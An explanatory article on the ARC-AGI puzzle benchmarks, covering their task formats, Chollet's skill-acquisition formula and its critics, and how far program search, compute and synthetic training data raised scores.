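# The ARC-AGI benchmarks: what they were designed to measure and how far they resisted brute-force scaling

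## What an ARC-AGI task asks and how the three versions differ

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the deep learning library Keras, published the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The puzzles are meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply knowledge already learned. Two more versions followed, in March 2025 and March 2026.

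The series became well known because ordinary people could solve the puzzles and AI systems, for about five years, mostly could not, even as language models grew enormously. But by November 2026 the best models scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. Much of the argument over this history is about whether the benchmarks ever resisted "brute force" and whether the systems that finally solved them relied on it. People use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

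Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, or ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmarks. It commissions and checks tasks, runs competitions with prize money and tests companies' models. Because it also writes much of the commentary on the results, its explanations of why its own benchmark held up need some outside support.

### One task from start to finish

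A task consists of a few example pairs of grids, each with an input and an output, and one new input grid. The same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for the new input.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a task for programmers in which every grid is two cells by two. Digits stand for colors, and 0 is the background. In the first example, the input has a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else, and the output is four 1s. The second input has a 4 in the bottom left corner, and its output is four 4s. The third has a 6 in the same corner, and its output is four 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, so the correct answer is four 8s.

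Most people will see immediately that the rule is to find the colored cell and fill the grid with its color. But the colored cell is in the left column in all three examples, so "fill the grid with whatever color is in the left column" fits them equally well, even though the left column of the test input contains only background. No example contains color 8 or has a colored cell in the bottom right corner, so a stored table of past inputs and outputs doesn't help. The solver has to choose, from several rules that fit the examples, the one that also works on the test input.

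Real tasks are larger and usually less obvious. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the colored objects and place each one in the hole that matches its shape.

Grids in the first two versions range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colors. A task typically has two to five example pairs and one test input, though some have more test inputs. The solver must work out the size of each output grid as well as its contents. Under the current rules, a solver gets two attempts at each test input (the original release allowed three). Official scoring gives no partial credit for a grid, so an answer with 899 of 900 cells right counts as wrong, though some developers track the share of correct cells while they work on a system.

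This strictness makes lucky guessing hopeless, since even a 10-by-10 output has 10<sup>100</sup> possible colorings. It also lets a few lines of code mark answers without a human judge. But automatic marking lets anyone produce and mark practice tasks by the million.

The main defense against rehearsal is keeping the test tasks hidden. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for training and development and holds back the rest in two sets. The semi-private set is used to test commercial models, so its tasks pass through the companies' servers. The private set stays on the competition's offline machines. ARC-AGI-2, for example, has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. A verified score is one that ARC Prize obtained itself on non-public tasks.

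### What a solver may need to know

Every task is supposed to be solvable with Core Knowledge alone. The term comes from a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and it covers the basic concepts that people have at birth or acquire in early childhood. These include the ideas that an object holds together and continues to exist when something covers it, and that things can be counted. They also include the ideas that shapes can be symmetrical, connected, or inside one another, and that some things move in pursuit of a goal. The tasks exclude historical facts, specialist vocabulary, and written language of any kind.

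ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains why the tasks leave out language. A puzzle in English would handicap an AI system without vast training on text, just as it would a person who reads no English. The score would then partly reflect exposure to a particular culture. More generally, a developer with unlimited data can train a system to do well at almost any single task, and the score then measures the developer's preparation. This matters to Chollet because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

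The restriction applies only to what the tasks require, so a system can still use other knowledge to solve them. A large language model has far more than a small child's concepts, and its training data may well include the 1,120 tasks that the foundation publishes, with answers, for ARC-AGI-2. People also see the puzzles as colored squares, while a language model usually receives them as rows of digits.

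### How machines attempt the tasks

A base model is a language model that answers without an extended reasoning phase. A reasoning model is trained further to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The chart in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost, and linked points show the same reasoning model at different levels of effort.

Pretraining scaling means enlarging a model and its general training data before anyone uses it. The foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes this as the dominant approach to AGI research from 2019 to 2024. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while attempting a particular task, through longer reasoning, more samples or search. Some competition teams also use test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights on the example pairs of the task it is about to solve.

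Program search is older and needs no language model. A programmer writes a library of small grid operations, such as rotating, mirroring, cropping and filling, and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the example outputs. It then runs that program on the test input. If the library contains "fill the grid with the one color that is not background", a one-step program solves the two-by-two task above. Longer programs are harder to find because each added step multiplies the number of combinations. A library of 100 operations yields 100 one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs, and a task with several interacting rules may need more than four steps.

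### The three versions

ARC-AGI-2 looks the same as ARC-AGI-1, but its tasks more often combine several rules, apply a rule differently depending on context, or introduce symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. The foundation also removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entrant had solved in the first competition, in 2020, because program search could solve them.

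ARC-AGI-3 replaces example pairs with small turn-based games. Each game has several levels and is shown on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so a percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is not the percentage of puzzles solved.

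The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of how models performed on all three versions.

| Version | Released | Format | What it added | Best verified score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Example pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30, ten colors | A test of new problems that needs only Core Knowledge | 98.5% (several models, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2) |
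| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Same as ARC-AGI-1 | Interacting rules, context and symbols; fewer tasks open to program search | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, up to 16 colors | Exploration, unstated goals, planning, efficiency in actions | 100% (GPT-6.2, with provider adapter) |

The 100% depends on the harness, which is the software around a model that presents the task, stores notes and passes on its answers. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The same gap between harnesses had appeared two months earlier with GPT-6 Astra, whose best scores were 62.7% with the standard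 harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Four things "brute force" can mean

Brute force means reaching a score by using more pretraining, program search, computation on each task, or practice on similar tasks, without learning more efficiently. The benchmarks resisted some of these much better than others.

For years, scaling up pretraining did little to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores. Chollet and Knoop's team reported that base models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives 50,000-fold over five years. Yet the best score was still only around 34%. Much of that result came from other methods, since the competitor Jack Cole reached 34% by training a model further on each task's examples. Prompting alone got less than 5% with a model of GPT-4's generation. In spring 2026, ARC Prize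 reported that the newest base models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Its explanation is that a base model can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. The low scores are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it.

Exhaustive program search did much better as early as 2020, when that year's competition winner solved 20% of the private tasks, mainly by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. When the organizers later pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. No single program came near that figure, and pooling overstates how well the method works because it picks the right entry for each task with hindsight. Still, Chollet and colleagues took the result as a sign that nearly half of the hidden set might be solvable by search, and they treated this as a defect of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2, which was meant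 to fix the defect, was much harder for the 2020 winner's method, which scored 1.6% on its semi-private tasks, compared with 17.0% on those of ARC-AGI-1.

A better search can still solve some tasks in the second version. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on its public evaluation tasks without a neural network, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Hand-built pattern detectors and a preference for short programs guide their search. It uses so little computation that it is hard to call brute force, though a result on public tasks is weaker evidence than one on hidden tasks.

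Models achieved high scores on ARC-AGI-1 by using more computation per task. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Spending a hundred times as much therefore raised the score by twelve percentage points. The 76% is more significant, because it was already more than double the 34% of early 2024. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for models at first, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored only 3.0% on it at medium effort. The foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2 with the slogan "Scale is Not Enough". Twenty months later GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, but models had changed in several ways by then, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much computation contributed.

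Training on masses of similar tasks is the hardest of the four to detect. A developer has a model invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After millions of rounds, a hidden task may closely resemble one the model has trained on, even if nobody leaked it. The foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believes something like this happened to the first two versions, whether by design or by accident. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colors ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC-AGI.

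That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data. It is much weaker evidence about the score, because the color scheme is public and a model could have learned it without practicing on millions of puzzles. The foundation took the risk seriously enough to keep most of ARC-AGI-3 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has far more public tasks than private ones. It released 25 games and held back 110, which it deliberately made harder than the public games and different in their mechanics.

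## The theory: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A model that has practiced on millions of similar puzzles may score as well as one that works out each puzzle afresh, but Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that only the second score would be good evidence of intelligence. The paper gives a formula for efficiency in learning new skills and introduces the puzzles as a practical test. The puzzles might be useful even if the formula is flawed, and a sound formula wouldn't guarantee that the puzzles measure what it describes.

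### Why skill at one task shows little

Many early AI researchers expected that a machine would have to think like a person to play good chess. Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* quotes Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that such a machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs eventually beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess.

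Chollet argues that skill is a sign of intelligence in people for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Evolution did not prepare people for chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game using general abilities such as memory and planning, and will probably be good at learning other things too. A programmer can use their own intelligence to design a program that plays well without learning the game this way, by writing in knowledge of chess and having a fast processor examine millions of positions.

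Training data can replace intelligence just as built-in knowledge can, so letting the machine learn for itself doesn't solve the problem. A Go program that plays millions of games against itself has far more experience than any human professional. In the extreme case, a table that lists the right answer for every situation has perfect skill at its task and no ability to handle anything else. ARC Prize describes this as developers "buying" skill with unlimited priors (what a system knows before it starts on a task) or unlimited training data. A fair comparison therefore has to account for each system's priors and experience.

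### Levels of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalize beyond the situations they were prepared for. The lowest level is no generalization, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching through every possible game. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier recognizes a cat in a new photograph. Broad generalization means handling a wide family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot with this ability could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those encountered before. Humans are the clearest example, and Chollet calls this ability "generality" when its scope is the range of tasks that people can handle.

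He also separates two meanings of "new". In system-centric generalization, the system handles situations it has not encountered before. In developer-aware generalization, its developers have not encountered them either. For example, a programmer might look through a set of test puzzles, write a special operation for each one, and then run the program on them. The program would pass the system-centric standard because it had never processed the puzzles before, but fail the developer-aware standard because the programmer did the generalizing.

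For people, the counterpart of the developer is evolution, which shaped the human brain before chess or driving existed. Hackett points out that the comparison breaks down because evolution can't anticipate future problems, while developers can guess what a hidden test will contain and prepare for it. He argues that a task the developer has correctly guessed should count as one the developer has already encountered.

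### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and measures it relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization required. To quantify this, he uses algorithmic information theory, in which the algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. H(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given x as input. If H(s | x) is much smaller than H(s), then x contains much of the information in s.

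Chollet applies this to solutions. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task at a chosen level of skill. He defines three quantities as fractions of Sol's length.

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts on the task:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol)

Experience, E, is the relevant information the system receives during training. Chollet counts only the information that is new to the system at each step, adds up these amounts, and divides the total by H(Sol).

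Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the initial system and TrainSol, the shortest program that deals perfectly with the training situations:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

GD is near zero when the test situations closely resemble the training situations, because a program that handles one will handle the other. It is close to 1 when the test situations are mostly unlike anything in training. This expression includes the initial system, which makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developer built in no longer counts as new.

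The full formula, with some of Chollet's subscripts removed, is:

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Intelligence of the system over a chosen scope of tasks |
| Avg<sub>T</sub> | Average over every task T in that scope |
| ω<sub>T</sub> | Weight for how much the task matters, which the person making the comparison chooses |
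| θ<sub>T</sub> | Level of skill that the system has to reach |
| C | A curriculum: a sequence of training situations and feedback that brings the system to that level |
| p<sub>C</sub> | Probability of that curriculum |
| Σ<sub>C</sub> | Sum over all the curricula that succeed |
| GD, P, E | Generalization difficulty, priors and experience |

Suppose two systems learn the same task and both end up getting 90% of the test cases right, so θ is 0.9 for each. Both start with a fifth of the solution (P = 0.2). System A gets the rest from three examples (E = 0.8). System B loses most of what it learns and needs 3,000 examples, which supply the same information several times over. Its E is 3.8, because information that a system receives and forgets counts again when it returns. Take ω as 1, a single curriculum for each system, and a generalization difficulty of 0.5 for both:

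System A: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45

System B: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.11

Both systems are 90% accurate, but A comes out four times as intelligent as B on this task. The real gap would probably be larger, because B's 3,000 examples also make the test cases less novel to it. If those examples reduced B's generalization difficulty to 0.1, its intelligence score would fall to about 0.02, a twentieth of A's. A third system, into which a programmer had written the whole solution, would also get 90% of the cases right, but its generalization difficulty, and therefore its intelligence on this task, would be zero.

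### What the theory implies about scale

On this view, more training data improves skill at tasks that resemble the data but helps little with tasks that nobody anticipated. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses this view to explain why ARC-AGI-1 scores rose so slowly up to early 2024. It argues that larger models memorized more while their generality stayed "roughly static".

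This explanation is partly circular. The team attributes the ARC-AGI scores to stalled generality, but its main evidence that generality had stalled is ARC-AGI itself. Avoiding this circularity would require another measure of generality.

A model's size and the amount of its training data don't directly lower its measured intelligence under this formula. A language model finishes its pretraining before it is given a particular puzzle, so what it learned in pretraining counts toward P, but only if it helps with that puzzle. A billion pages of contract law would add almost nothing to a model's priors for a grid puzzle. Knowledge that overlaps with the solution does lower measured intelligence, which is why practice on near-copies of the test matters so much.

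Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information, though he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could measure. In program search, the hand-written library of operations counts as priors, but the amount of searching doesn't affect the score. A system that solved a completely new task by trying 100 million programs could therefore be rated highly intelligent.

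Chollet's team wrote in their 2024 report that a score now has to be attributed to an approach and its compute budget together. They estimated that a language model could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by writing, testing and debugging about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) also treat computing cost as part of what the benchmark measures.

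That seems reasonable, since people solve these puzzles cheaply, but it adds something to the 2019 formula and gives "inefficient" two meanings that are easy to confuse. The o3 preview used computation inefficiently, needing thousands of dollars per task for its highest score. The formula, however, measures efficiency by how much relevant knowledge or practice a model needs, which can't be determined from the cost alone.

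### From the formula to a percentage

Several features of ARC-AGI follow from the theory. Each task includes only a few example pairs, which limits the experience a solver gets from it. If every task has its own rule, solving one provides little practice for the next. Hidden test sets prevent both developers and their systems from seeing the tasks. The restriction to Core Knowledge is meant to let people and machines start with similar priors, though how well this works depends on the tasks.

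The score on the first two versions is nevertheless the percentage of test tasks solved, and does not include GD, P or E. Hackett notes that the prize leaderboards of 2024 and 2025 recorded skill alone, and that limits on hardware rewarded efficiency only weakly. He considers two more direct ways to measure efficiency. Organizers could fix a level of skill and compare the resources systems need to reach it, but engineers would then build for that level. Or they could fix the resources and compare skill, but nobody has a fair way to add up the resources behind very different designs.

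Chollet designed the test to avoid this problem. If all solvers have the same relevant knowledge and amount of practice, they differ only in how many tasks they solve, so ranking them by the percentage solved would give the same order as ranking them by the formula.

The formula can't be calculated directly because, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*, no algorithm can compute H for every string, or even stay within a fixed margin of the right value. He also shows that the result depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language adds at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant can matter a great deal in a ratio such as GD. Suppose the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 100, so GD is 0.01 and the task requires almost no generalization. In a language where both programs are a million units longer,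 GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, which means the same task requires nearly the maximum amount of generalization.

Gurevich accepts that agreeing on a single language with little built into it would solve the second problem in principle. He regards the mathematics as motivation and inspiration, and doesn't think Chollet's approach really needs it. If he is right, the case for the benchmark depends on the informal idea of efficient learning and on whether the design holds priors and experience constant.

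ARC-AGI has not held experience constant. By late 2024, competitors could train on 400,000 extra ARC-like tasks, according to Chollet and Knoop's team. They could also use Re-ARC, a program that generates unlimited new versions of the 400 public training tasks. A system trained this way has far more experience than the few example pairs in each test task provide. The team that won in 2025 improved on an earlier system mainly by using more and better synthetic data, and Hackett concludes that its system was probably less intelligent, by Chollet's definition, than the 2024 winner. He didn't measure this, and extra data counts as experience only if it is relevant, but the scores alone don't show which system was more intelligent.

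Priors are no easier to control. Hackett argues that a language model trained on descriptions of IQ tests and human vision makes its developer more "aware" of what a puzzle test may contain, even if the developer never looks at a puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) similarly accept that a model can overfit even a private test if the public and private tasks are too much alike and the model has trained on enough public data. They can't say how much this raised scores on the first two versions. Test designers face a conflict because public results are a useful guide to private ones when the two sets are similar, but developer-aware generalization requires the private tasks to be surprising.

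These leaks mostly push scores up. A low score from a model with vast training data is therefore more informative than a high one, because the model had many advantages over a person who sees three examples. A low score still isn't conclusive, since the model might fail for an unrelated reason, such as trouble reading a grid as rows of digits. A high score could come from efficient learning, extensive relevant preparation, or both. The long failure of base models fits Chollet's theory well, but the later success of reasoning models is much harder to interpret.

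Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, Chollet and colleagues wrote that its scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. This implies that the percentage scores on earlier versions did not provide one.

### Objections to the definition

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, objects to taking humans as the standard. It argues that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. The paper also argues that it is contradictory to call an ability "general" and then limit it to what humans can do. It rejects the reply from Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk that the brain can in principle learn anything computable,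 because no brain has unlimited time and memory.

Chollet had already conceded much of this in 2019. He wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are closely related. He concluded that a test of intelligence has to state its scope, and that the scope should be the human range if the goal is to build human-like AI.

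Goldfeder and colleagues would extend the scope to important tasks that humans can't do. They disagree with Chollet about which tasks to include and what to call the result, but share his central idea that the speed of adapting to new tasks is the right thing to measure.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also finds the definition too centered on humans. His more interesting objection is that a definition based on learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. If student A learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and student B starts slowly but overtakes A near the end, Chen argues that such a definition can't determine which student is more intelligent. Chollet's formula doesn't assume a constant rate, because it measures what a system needs to reach a stated level of skill, θ. A can therefore rank higher at one level and B at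 another. But Chen is right that there may be no single ranking, which a benchmark that reports only one number doesn't show.

Chen also doubts that "learning" means the same thing for people and machines. An AI system usually trains toward a fixed objective, whereas people learn continuously and often without being shown the right answers. A tester therefore has to choose which kind of learning to examine. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 provide worked examples, while ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to work out what to do by acting.

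Others separate intelligence from learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a language model with frozen parameters as intelligent within a domain if it always answers correctly there, even though it can't learn. The paper treats the speed of acquiring skills as a separate dimension. Chollet would call the model's ability a skill. The difference is largely a choice of words, but reasoning models complicate it. Their parameters also stay fixed while they work on a puzzle, yet they can write out and test ideas about an unfamiliar rule.

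The best-known rival formula comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who presented it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent π, their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here μ is any computable environment, V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected reward in it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that a plain average is impossible because there are infinitely many environments. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> solves this by giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

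This measure doesn't depend on a human range of tasks. It also doesn't account for how the agent acquired its abilities, so an agent with every useful response built in gets full credit. That works for measuring what a system can do, but Chollet wanted to avoid crediting built-in responses this way.

Legg and Hutter's formula has the same technical problems as Chollet's, and arguably worse ones. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls it "practically uncomputable". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that the choice of reference machine (in effect, the programming language) can make an agent's result depend almost entirely on a single environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the result. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes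 Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's and calls both "highly subjective". Replacing one formula with the other would not answer Gurevich's criticism.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make universal measurement more practical. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a test that could compare machines, animals and even extraterrestrials without a human bias. Chollet's argument about scope also applies to this test. Any practical test has to favor some problems over others, and he prefers to choose them openly, with people as the reference.

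The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt in a reply that Gurevich published. Valiant accepts that Chollet has a model, but asks what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, and doubts that any model can capture everything people mean by "intelligence". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that the choice of definition can change the conclusion. He applied five families of definitions to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the definition based on performance supported the claim, but the other four, including the one based on skill acquisition, did not. He did all the scoring himself, so the exact verdicts carry limited weight, but he is right that such definitions measure different quantities.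 Chollet's definition can still be useful if it describes something real. The natural evidence for that would be that systems which do well on ARC-AGI also learn other unfamiliar tasks efficiently.

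## Task design: how combining rules was meant to defeat memorization and search

A benchmark can measure efficient learning only if its hidden tasks require learning, and by 2024 the makers of ARC-AGI-1 had concluded that many of its hidden tasks didn't. They designed ARC-AGI-2 to test compositional generalization, the ability to combine known rules or concepts in new ways. They hoped this would defeat both models that had memorized other puzzles and programs that tried every short solution.

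### The faults of ARC-AGI-1

The 2020 contest exposed the main fault, which was that program search could solve many of the tasks. The entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by this method. That pooled figure relies on hindsight, but in their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues say that an exhaustive search program by Agnis Liukis eventually reached 40% on its own.

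The 2019 formula does not account for the amount of searching, so the makers' concern was practical. If processor time is enough to solve nearly half the hidden tasks, nearly half the score may measure little else.

The organizers also used the same 100 private tasks in all four contests from 2020 to 2024, and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants couldn't see the tasks, but they could learn a little about them from each score. If a competitor added an operation that extends lines to the edge of the grid, and the score rose from 20 to 21, they could infer that a hidden task probably needed that operation, and keep it. After thousands of trials, a program may suit those 100 tasks unusually well. Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk, though they don't estimate how many points it added. In the first ARC-AGI-2 contest, the live leaderboard used semi-private tasks,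 and entrants learned their private scores only after the contest closed.

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, when program search was still the leading method. By its launch in March 2025, the benchmark also had to resist reasoning models. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2025) said it had studied where these models failed and designed new tasks around those failures.

### Four ways to combine rules

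Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a rule that fits in a few words, such as "objects fall down". Chollet and colleagues describe four ways ARC-AGI-2 goes beyond such rules and illustrate each with a published task.

Task 898e7135, the puzzle mentioned earlier, combines several rules. The solver must crop the picture, resize the objects and fit them into matching holes. None of these operations is hard by itself, but a solver that works out only two of the three gets no credit, and a search program that only checks for an exact match gets no signal that it was close.

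In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position and orientation depend on where the previous one ended up. There is practically no way to tell where the sixth object goes without placing the first five. Errors also accumulate, so a solver that places each object correctly 95% of the time would place ten in a row correctly only about 60% of the time.

In task b5ca7ac4, the rule changes with context. The solver separates out some shapes and stacks them at the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the color of a shape's outline. A program would express this as a condition, doing one thing if the outline is one color and another if it isn't. Conditions greatly increase the number of programs a search has to consider. With 100 possible operations there are 100 one-step programs, but with 100 possible tests and 100 operations for each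 branch there are a million programs with a single condition.

**Symbols defined within the task (e3721c99).** The grid includes a key, like the one on a map, made of colored rectangles with holes in them. Each rectangle gives the color for any shape with the same number of holes. This rule is specific to the puzzle, so the solver has to work it out from the examples. According to ARC Prize, reasoning models looked for symmetry, tried mirroring and noticed connecting elements, but did not treat the rectangles as a key.

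The categories overlap. The launch announcement uses task cbebaa4b as its example of interacting rules, while the technical report uses it as an example of dependent steps. ARC Prize also says that the same models could consistently find and apply rules when a task had only one or very few. That would be strong evidence that combining rules was the obstacle, but ARC Prize gives no counts to support the claim.

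### Why combining rules hurts blind search

With a library of n operations, a blind search has n<sup>d</sup> programs of d steps to try. The table below illustrates this for a library of 100 operations and a computer that tests a million programs a second.

| Steps in the program | Programs to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 100 seconds |
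| 6 | 10<sup>12</sup> | about 12 days |
| 8 | 10<sup>16</sup> | about 317 years |

Faster hardware is little help, because a computer 100 times as fast can manage only one more step in the same time.

The calculation depends heavily on the library. With 22 operations there are about 5.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> eight-step programs, and the same computer would get through them in 15 hours. But a smaller or simpler library usually needs more steps for the same task, so the number of steps depends on both the task and the library. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) presents a programming language for such puzzles in which turning every colored cell red takes four instructions. Another library might have a single operation for it.

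In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues say that the average number of steps rose from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 to 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2, without explaining there what counts as a step. With a library of 100 operations, 2.7 steps corresponds to about 250,000 programs, which the computer in the table would test in a quarter of a second. If difficulty depended only on this average, ARC-AGI-2 would have been easy for the search programs of 2020. Part of the reason it wasn't is probably that the average hides the longest programs, which take up most of the search time. Operations also need settings, such as which color to use or how far to move an object, and these multiply the choices at every step. Search also fails if the library lacks an operation that the task needs.

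The table also doesn't account for guesses about which operations to try first. A person who sees that every object in the output is upside down tries a flip without first considering 100 operations. A neural network can learn to make similar guesses, and a search that starts with the most promising programs may find a solution without trying most of the others.

Ouellette tested this in a controlled experiment. He trained a small network on 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell, or doing one after the other, and tested it on seven tasks that combined the same operations in new ways. Some of the seven needed much longer programs than any in the training data. At each step, the network proposed likely next instructions, the system ran them, and the network continued from the resulting grid. With three minutes per puzzle, this system solved a median of 80% over five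 runs. The same network without search, taking only its first guess at each step, solved 10%. Ouellette left out blind search because the space of programs was too large for the time limit.

So composition is a much weaker defense against guided search than against blind search. But guidance could not help with tasks outside what the system's language could express. On real ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, the system solved 83% of those within the language, which came to only 1.5% of the whole set. Among other things, the language had no way to detect and move objects.

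In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) got further by combining a library of 22 basic operations with a large language model. Their system uses the model to propose operations that might explain each example, keeps the proposals that recur across examples, and gives them to a language model as hints. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the language model alone solved 15%. Hints raised this to 20.5%, and adding a vote among repeated answers raised it to 24.4%. Voting without hints reached only 17.5%, so more attempts alone don't explain the gain.

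In late 2024, Chollet and colleagues found that searches guided by neural networks and exhaustive searches both scored around 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with similar computing budgets. Many of that version's rules were short enough for exhaustive search to match guided search, but the arithmetic suggests that guided search would do better on longer rules.

ARC Prize wrote at the launch that a brute-force search with unlimited time and resources could eventually solve ARC-AGI, and that this would not count as intelligence. The designers aimed to make such a search require too much time and computation to be practical.

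### Keeping the tasks different from one another

Combining rules does little to prevent memorization if the same combination recurs across tasks. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that some ARC-AGI-1 tasks were so simple that they overlapped with patterns found elsewhere. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared all the candidate tasks that had passed testing on people. They marked two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both, then reviewed the marked pairs together before choosing the final set.

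If one task requires coloring the largest object red and another requires coloring it blue, a single program could solve both by finding the largest object and copying the color used in the examples, so the benchmark should include only one of them. In terms of Chollet's formula, the solution to the first task contains nearly all of the solution to the second, and a system that has practiced on one has little left to learn from the other.

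The test needs judgment because anyone can join two unrelated programs into one by adding a condition that chooses between them, so the reviewers had to decide whether a program would generalize. They did this by eye, and the 360 evaluation tasks alone make 64,620 pairs to compare.

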